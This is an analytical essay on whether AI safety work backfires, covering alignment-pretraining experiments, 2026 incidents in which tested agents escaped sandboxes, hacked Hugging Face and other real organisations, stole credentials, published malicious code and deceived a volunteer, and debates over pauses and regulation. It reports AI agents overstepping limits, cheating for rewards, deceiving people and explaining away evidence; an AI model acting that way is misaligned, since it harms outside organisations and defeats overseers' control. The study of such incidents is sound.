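Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

- The ordinary version learned from unfiltered web text.
- For the filtered version, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-humans. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the text.
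- For the "bad examples" version, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- For the "good examples" version, they added the same amount of text in which an AI faces similar choices and acts as people intended.

They then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents matched the scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety. The researchers wrote none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks, to check whether the effect carried over to them.

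| Version | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary version did worse than the filtered one by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other, so text about AI did make the model behave worse. But the filter removed science fiction, news and technical writing together, and none of the four versions had only the safety writing removed, so the effect of safety writing alone is unknown. If it caused a fifth of the 14-point gap, for example, that would be about 3 points.

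The added bad examples had a weaker effect than the hypothesis suggests. They raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 percentage points on the scenarios they matched and did not raise it on the others. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per version, so the 6-point difference might be partly chance. A model that picked answers at random would also choose the harmful one half the time, so a rate of 51 percent is as consistent with no preference as with a bad one.

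After the kind of further training companies give models before release, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, while the version with good examples did so 9 percent of the time. The version with bad examples ended up safer than the ordinary one, perhaps because the later training could correct a behaviour more easily once the model had a clear representation of it. Bad examples did lasting damage only in some variants, where the researchers added them late in training.

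OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones and one on neither, then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original scenarios, the copies came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On five of seven conversational tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one of the other two, the copy trained on bad documents did better. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average.

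OpenAI's researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect, and they thought 340 million tokens might have been too few. They also suggested that the extra documents could have made the models better at recognising a test rather than better behaved. Still, the harm mostly disappeared with this larger model and more realistic set of tests.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training will matter increasingly. It cites an estimate that reasoning training would grow from 1–10 percent of computing power to 50 percent by 2026, but admits that no formal argument links a share of computing power to a share of a model's values. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping control, so it is defending its own work. The group regards a 2025 experiment by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic as the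 clearest example of such a prophecy. Hu's team trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to earn rewards, and the models became somewhat more deceptive and flattering. The further training that companies normally apply removed the worst of this behaviour.

Warnings about AI can make a model behave worse, at least a small model answering multiple-choice questions, but this gives little reason to stop publishing them. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked about as well whether or not the warnings were filtered out of the training text, so the warnings did little further harm once those examples were included. Many of the examples even describe an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The examples lowered scores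 on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

That makes this a good case of Hirschman's correctable side effect. A developer can measure it and fix it in the next model without asking anyone to keep quiet. Turner likewise advised developers to change how they train AI rather than what people say about it. He also doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of tokens.

### Safety tests that reached real systems

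Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. They usually have it try to break into a simulated network. For these tests they usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for cyberattacks, so that they can measure what the model itself can do. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that models in such tests had attacked real systems.

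A test of a model's hacking ability can do harm because of its purpose or because of how people run it. Testers have to switch off the filters to measure the model's full ability, so that risk comes from the purpose. Monitoring the model during the test doesn't weaken the measurement, so failing to monitor it is poor execution.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying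 that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The purpose of the test contributed to the breach, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for customers (2026). But much of the failure was in execution. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many other settings, and it later calculated that the same monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs.

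Ordinary development had also produced the behaviour before the test began. Agents first gained forbidden internet access in May, during training, and OpenAI found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The admission is more believable because it would have been easier for OpenAI to blame security alone. A company that never tested for dangerous abilities could have trained the same agents, though they would have had no reason to search Hugging Face for the answers to this test.

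The outside evidence for that is limited. METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what happened in May therefore rests on OpenAI's own records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do agree that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

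OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

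Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had an open internet connection, so this figure can't show how often Claude attacks real systems when it can.

Here the cause looks even more like poor execution. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests. Closing the connection would have made the test safer without spoiling it. Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The oldest of the three models involved had kept attacking after concluding in its reasoning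 that the target was real, while the newest had stopped.

Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. Ordinary flawed tasks can therefore produce the behaviour without any safety test. Because Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, the experiment can't show how far such tasks explain the real incidents.

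The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times in July, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

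Of the three cases, AISI's comes closest to a safety measure doing harm by design. Its staff had given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do, and had switched off the filters. Both were common practice. The institute sells no AI, so it wouldn't have been running these agents without a safety purpose.

Even so, some of the fault was in how AISI ran the test. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs set up the task incorrectly, so that it seemed impossible within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even when the task was set up correctly. AISI now plans to restrict internet access and block forbidden actions as they happen. If that works, it can keep measuring hacking ability without exposing strangers to it.

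A critic can fairly answer that "poor execution" excuses too much. Three well-resourced organisations made similar mistakes within a few months, so such mistakes are part of testing as it is practised. If every future test went equally badly, it would not help that a perfect one would be harmless. The distinction still matters, because poor execution is a reason to fix the tests, while harm that no amount of care could prevent would be a reason to stop them.

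### Weighing the harm against the benefit

A single breach proves that a safety test can harm outsiders, but not that testing makes the world less safe overall. That also depends on how much harm the tests prevented, which can't be counted directly. Suppose a testing programme causes one breach a year, and releasing an untested model would risk a breach 50 times as harmful. Testing would prevent as much harm as it causes if it lowered the yearly chance of the larger breach by 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and no organisation has published real ones.

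The three organisations did learn something from their tests. OpenAI reported unknown software flaws to the maker of the product, Anthropic found break-ins dating back to April that nobody had noticed, and AISI saw an AI deceive real people without being told to. The incidents also led to the pauses described in the previous section. But lessons from an accident count in favour of testing only if there was no less harmful way to learn them, and Anthropic's later simulations reproduced much of the behaviour without touching anyone's systems. Anthropic needed the real incidents to know what to simulate, though, so the incidents deserve some of the credit.

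The most visible incidents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which all put unusual effort into safety, but Leicht's *Locked Down* calls this a "transient artefact" of their having the most capable models before others did. They are also among the few organisations that search their records for such incidents and publish what they find. METR had by then documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If Leicht is right, similar break-ins should begin to appear at developers that do little safety testing, provided someone there looks for them.

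## Who makes the backfire claim, and whether it changes with the evidence

In 2022, behavioural scientists arguing over nudges accused each other of helping opponents of reform. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had argued that nudges, small changes to labels and defaults that steer people without forcing them, draw support away from larger reforms. Sunstein, who co-wrote the book that made nudges famous, replied that one of their passages "could have come directly from" Hirschman.

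Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, replied that Sunstein had reversed the sides. Hirschman's reactionaries opposed sweeping changes like universal suffrage and the welfare state, whereas Chater and Loewenstein wanted sweeping changes, such as tight limits on firearms and a pension reform like Australia's. They thought nudges suited people who didn't want such changes. Their best example is BP, which drew attention away from oil companies and toward motorists by promoting a personal carbon calculator. They proposed "blaming the individual" as a fourth reactionary argument and admitted that researchers like themselves had helped to spread it. They added that saying a measure backfires "is not reactionary when it is true."

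They are right about that, and Sunstein largely agrees, since he accepts that a few nudges backfire. The main dispute is whether countries with fewer nudges would have passed more taxes and bans. Chater and Loewenstein cite a survey in which people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge. Sunstein objects that a survey can't show that any country rejected a carbon tax for this reason, and that the United States passed a far-reaching climate law in 2022 when it already had climate nudges. Chater and Loewenstein reply that he uses surveys himself. Each side also called the other reactionary, which didn't help settle the dispute.

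Sunstein also suggests, more usefully, that people believe a claim more readily when they want it to be true, and that some people enjoy hearing that a reform is hopeless. The same bias affects reformers, who would like to believe that their critics are only repeating an old formula.

### Opposite camps, same charge

People with opposite goals say that AI safety work backfires. Salon quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's October 2023 statement that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI would have prevented without the delay "a form of murder". If safety advocates aim to save lives, his claim is the perversity thesis in its full form. Torres, from outside the safety field, and Ellen, from within it, both want AI to slow down and say that safety work has sped it up.

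Andreessen thinks safety work slows AI down, so the three can't all be right about its net effect on speed. They could be right about different kinds of safety work if laws slow AI and safety-minded companies speed it up. Andreessen's firm seems to believe that laws slow AI, since it helped set up a campaign fund against politicians who favour strict rules.

Supporters of regulation also make perversity arguments, in their case against deregulation. Abiri says that governments that drop safety rules to win the AI race end up less secure, because rivals soon catch up and every country then faces dangerous systems that nobody oversees.

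The label "rhetoric of reaction" fits an accelerationist, a defender of regulation and two critics who want AI to slow down. Applying it doesn't refute any of them, and all four need the same evidence to support their claims.

### Testimony to the Senate

Industry witnesses have mostly made the futility argument rather than the perversity one. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and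 compared the industry to a gold rush.

Leach sees a contradiction in how industry representatives describe AI, as unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would stifle it. The two descriptions are consistent if the witnesses mean that somebody will build AI whatever Congress does, and that strict American rules would only give another country the lead. But a witness who says this has moved from Hirschman's futility thesis to his jeopardy thesis. The rules would then have a large effect, and the question is whether that effect would be bad.

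She also noticed that claims lost their caveats as people repeated them. Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The story that Colombia's Law 200 had harmed tenants spread in a similar way, through people who found it so familiar that they didn't check it.

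### Ten statements

The table lists ten dated statements from the debate. "None known" means the speaker has published no known change of mind. This is weak evidence of stubbornness, since few people correct their old columns.

| Date | Speaker | Argument | Evidence offered | Revised since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Imminent danger: laboratories must pause | A race to build systems that nobody can reliably control | Hardened: it called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 |
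| September 2023 | William Dally, Nvidia | Futility: the technology has already spread | Published algorithms and easily copied software | None known |
| October 2023 | Marc Andreessen | Perversity: slowing AI costs lives | The lives that future AI could save | None known |
| May 2024 | Tyler Cowen | Futility: the safety movement has died | A Senate plan, new products, rising markets | None known |
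| June 2024 | Émile Torres | Perversity: people who feared AGI started the race | Investments, conferences, Altman's post about Yudkowsky | None known |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, quoted by Abiri | Jeopardy: rules endanger America's lead | China's aim of overtaking by 2030 | Partly: Altman backed a slower pace in September 2026 |
| 2025 | Gilad Abiri | Perversity: dropping rules makes countries less secure | A shrinking American lead, studies of other regulation | None known |
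| 2025 | Remmelt Ellen | Perversity: safety researchers sped up AI | Karen Hao's history, research papers, funding records | None known |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Perversity: pausing alone makes the world less safe | Rivals' speed, no federal rules | Partly, from September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Imminent danger: AI agents could take over the internet | The Hugging Face break-in, faster AI research | Restated in November 2026 |

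OpenAI and Anthropic, the two speakers that changed course, are companies that saw their own agents break into other organisations' systems. They also have to decide every few weeks whether to train or release something, which makes new facts hard to ignore. A commentator faces almost no consequences for leaving a claim unchanged.

Safety advocates' warnings of imminent danger need the same scrutiny, because Hirschman thought this was the argument reformers could most easily do without. The 2023 pause letter set no date after which its warning would count as wrong. Developers have since trained many systems stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, yet the letter's supporters have increased their demands. They can say that the 2026 break-ins are what they warned about. But a warning is hard to learn from if bad behaviour and three years without a catastrophe both seem to confirm it.

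Amodei argues that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He says the models were too weak to deceive or hack anyone, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about research, but it is weaker when applied to law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that governments move very slowly. If they do, giving legislators an earlier start would have had some value.

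His own warning is more specific. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Testers can measure at least part of agents' ability to do this on simulated networks, so by September 2027 he should be able to say whether he was right.

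### Cowen's death notice

In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead in a Bloomberg column that The Irish Times also carried. He offered more evidence than most people who argue futility. He pointed out that Senate leaders wanted to fund AI research and keep ahead of China, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released better products that spring, and that stock markets were at new highs. Leading journals weren't publishing models in which AI ends the world, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now predicted only modest economic effects. Nick Bostrom had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

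The Senate plan and the products are decent evidence that the movement had lost influence that spring. The rest is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Investors can't collect on a bet that humanity will end, so share prices would barely reflect a small chance of it. Acemoglu's forecast concerned how much AI would add to the economy, and a technology with modest average effects can still carry a small chance of disaster. *Science* also published a paper that same month in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned of extreme risks, although they made their case without a formal model.

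Cowen also wrote that the biggest obstacle to AI development was the hundreds of bills pending in state legislatures, including California's. Safety advocates were behind only some of them, but they were sponsoring SB 1047, so their movement could hardly have been dead. Cowen thought federal law would probably override state law, as it often had. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing what a federal law should contain, and he wanted states to be free to go further.

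He advised building AI, letting people use it and fixing problems as they appear, as people did with printing and computers. This is Hirschman's trial and error, which helps less when the first mistake is very large.

On the movement itself, he mistook a low point for an end.

### "If one developer paused"

In 2026 Anthropic, a company founded for safety, made a backfire claim about its own safety rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in its original policy of September 2023, the company promised to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic replaced this rule on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released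 one as good or better.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a perversity argument. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development by itself, which is a futility argument. The two arguments are compatible because a lone pause might not change the field's speed but could still leave it with fewer careful developers.

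Anthropic had some evidence for the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws, but it acknowledged that only some of this had happened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic therefore used an existing provision, though many people had thought the promise was binding.

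Gan's race model gives a rough idea of what the claim requires. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with three laboratories and 53 percent with two, because the remaining two race less hard. For one laboratory's departure to make things worse, losing its research and example would have to add more than 22 percentage points to the risk. The model treats the laboratories as identical, so it leaves out what Anthropic considers most important, that it is more careful than its rivals. Still, a lone pause has a benefit as well as a drawback. In the passage that justifies the change, Anthropic mentions the drawback but estimates neither.

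Amodei's position changed over the following months. In January he had criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that recalled religion or science fiction, but he had also warned that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. He cited two new facts, that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

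He changed his mind about slowing down, but he still did not want Anthropic to do it alone. In September, the only unconditional commitment he made for Anthropic was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Limits on pace would come through agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake. A month later Anthropic published a roadmap that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safety of particular models.

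Then, with its November delays, Anthropic did slow down alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The February argument has therefore narrowed to roughly the claim that a long pause by one company helps careless rivals, but a short delay doesn't. That is more believable, because rivals can't set the pace until they have caught up. It also suggests that a company can safely wait only about as long as its lead lasts, and Amodei hasn't said how long that is.

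Soon after Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, which counts against the idea that a company acting alone achieves nothing. Mowshowitz thinks that neither company has fully delivered, because evaluators with an employee's access would also see trade secrets. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing. That may be true, but Amodei's motives don't affect whether a pause by one company would help careless rivals.

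*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a better objection. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to say which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination.

Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. If he would refuse even a worldwide pause, the danger from careless competitors is not his deciding reason.

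### Signs that a claim has outlasted its evidence

The statements above suggest five warning signs.

- **No counterfactual.** The speaker describes what followed a measure but not what would have happened without it. Torres allows that DeepMind might only have started later without Yudkowsky's conference, then concludes that without people like him there would probably be no race at all.
- **No size.** Without a number of months, lives or percentage points, nobody can weigh the harm against the benefit. Bauschard's complaint about the Chinese lead is of this kind.
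- **Switching between perversity and futility.** The speaker falls back on futility when the perversity claim fails, without changing the outcome at issue.
- **The same verdict on every measure.** Ellen holds that scaling up GPT and founding Anthropic each sped up AI so much that nothing else the founders did could compensate. Ellen may be right about those two decisions, but on this view no later evidence about Anthropic's conduct could change the verdict.
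- **No change after contrary facts.** The speaker repeats the claim after events have gone against it. This sign takes time to appear, and it requires that the speaker has returned to the subject.

A claim can show all five signs and still be true. The signs indicate only that hearing the claim again gives no further reason to believe it. Most people show one or two of the signs on any subject they care about, so a single sign means little.

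Oliver Habryka's estimate of how far RLHF sped up AI does well on this test. He stated a counterfactual, estimated the speedup in weeks so that others could dispute it line by line, and blamed one technique rather than safety research in general. When Paul Christiano challenged him, the two compared assumptions and narrowed their disagreement. This doesn't prove Habryka right, but readers can see what would make either man wrong.

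Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI causes deaths leaves little room for evidence, because it applies equally to a six-week delay, a testing law and a worldwide ban. It also implicitly compares having AI with not having it. A delay means having AI later, so the deaths it causes are among people who die in the meantime.

Their number is easy to bound. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. Suppose, generously, that powerful AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A month's delay would then cost 5 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8 billion, so the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

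5 million / 8 billion = 0.06 percentage points.

In Gan's model, an extra month lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points, more than thirty times the break-even reduction. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even reduction falls to 0.006 percentage points.

An accelerationist can reply that delay doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe, or that it raises the chance by letting a careless developer build advanced AI first. This is a serious answer, and Anthropic gave it in February. But it depends on whether slower AI is safer, which has almost nothing to do with the people AI might cure.
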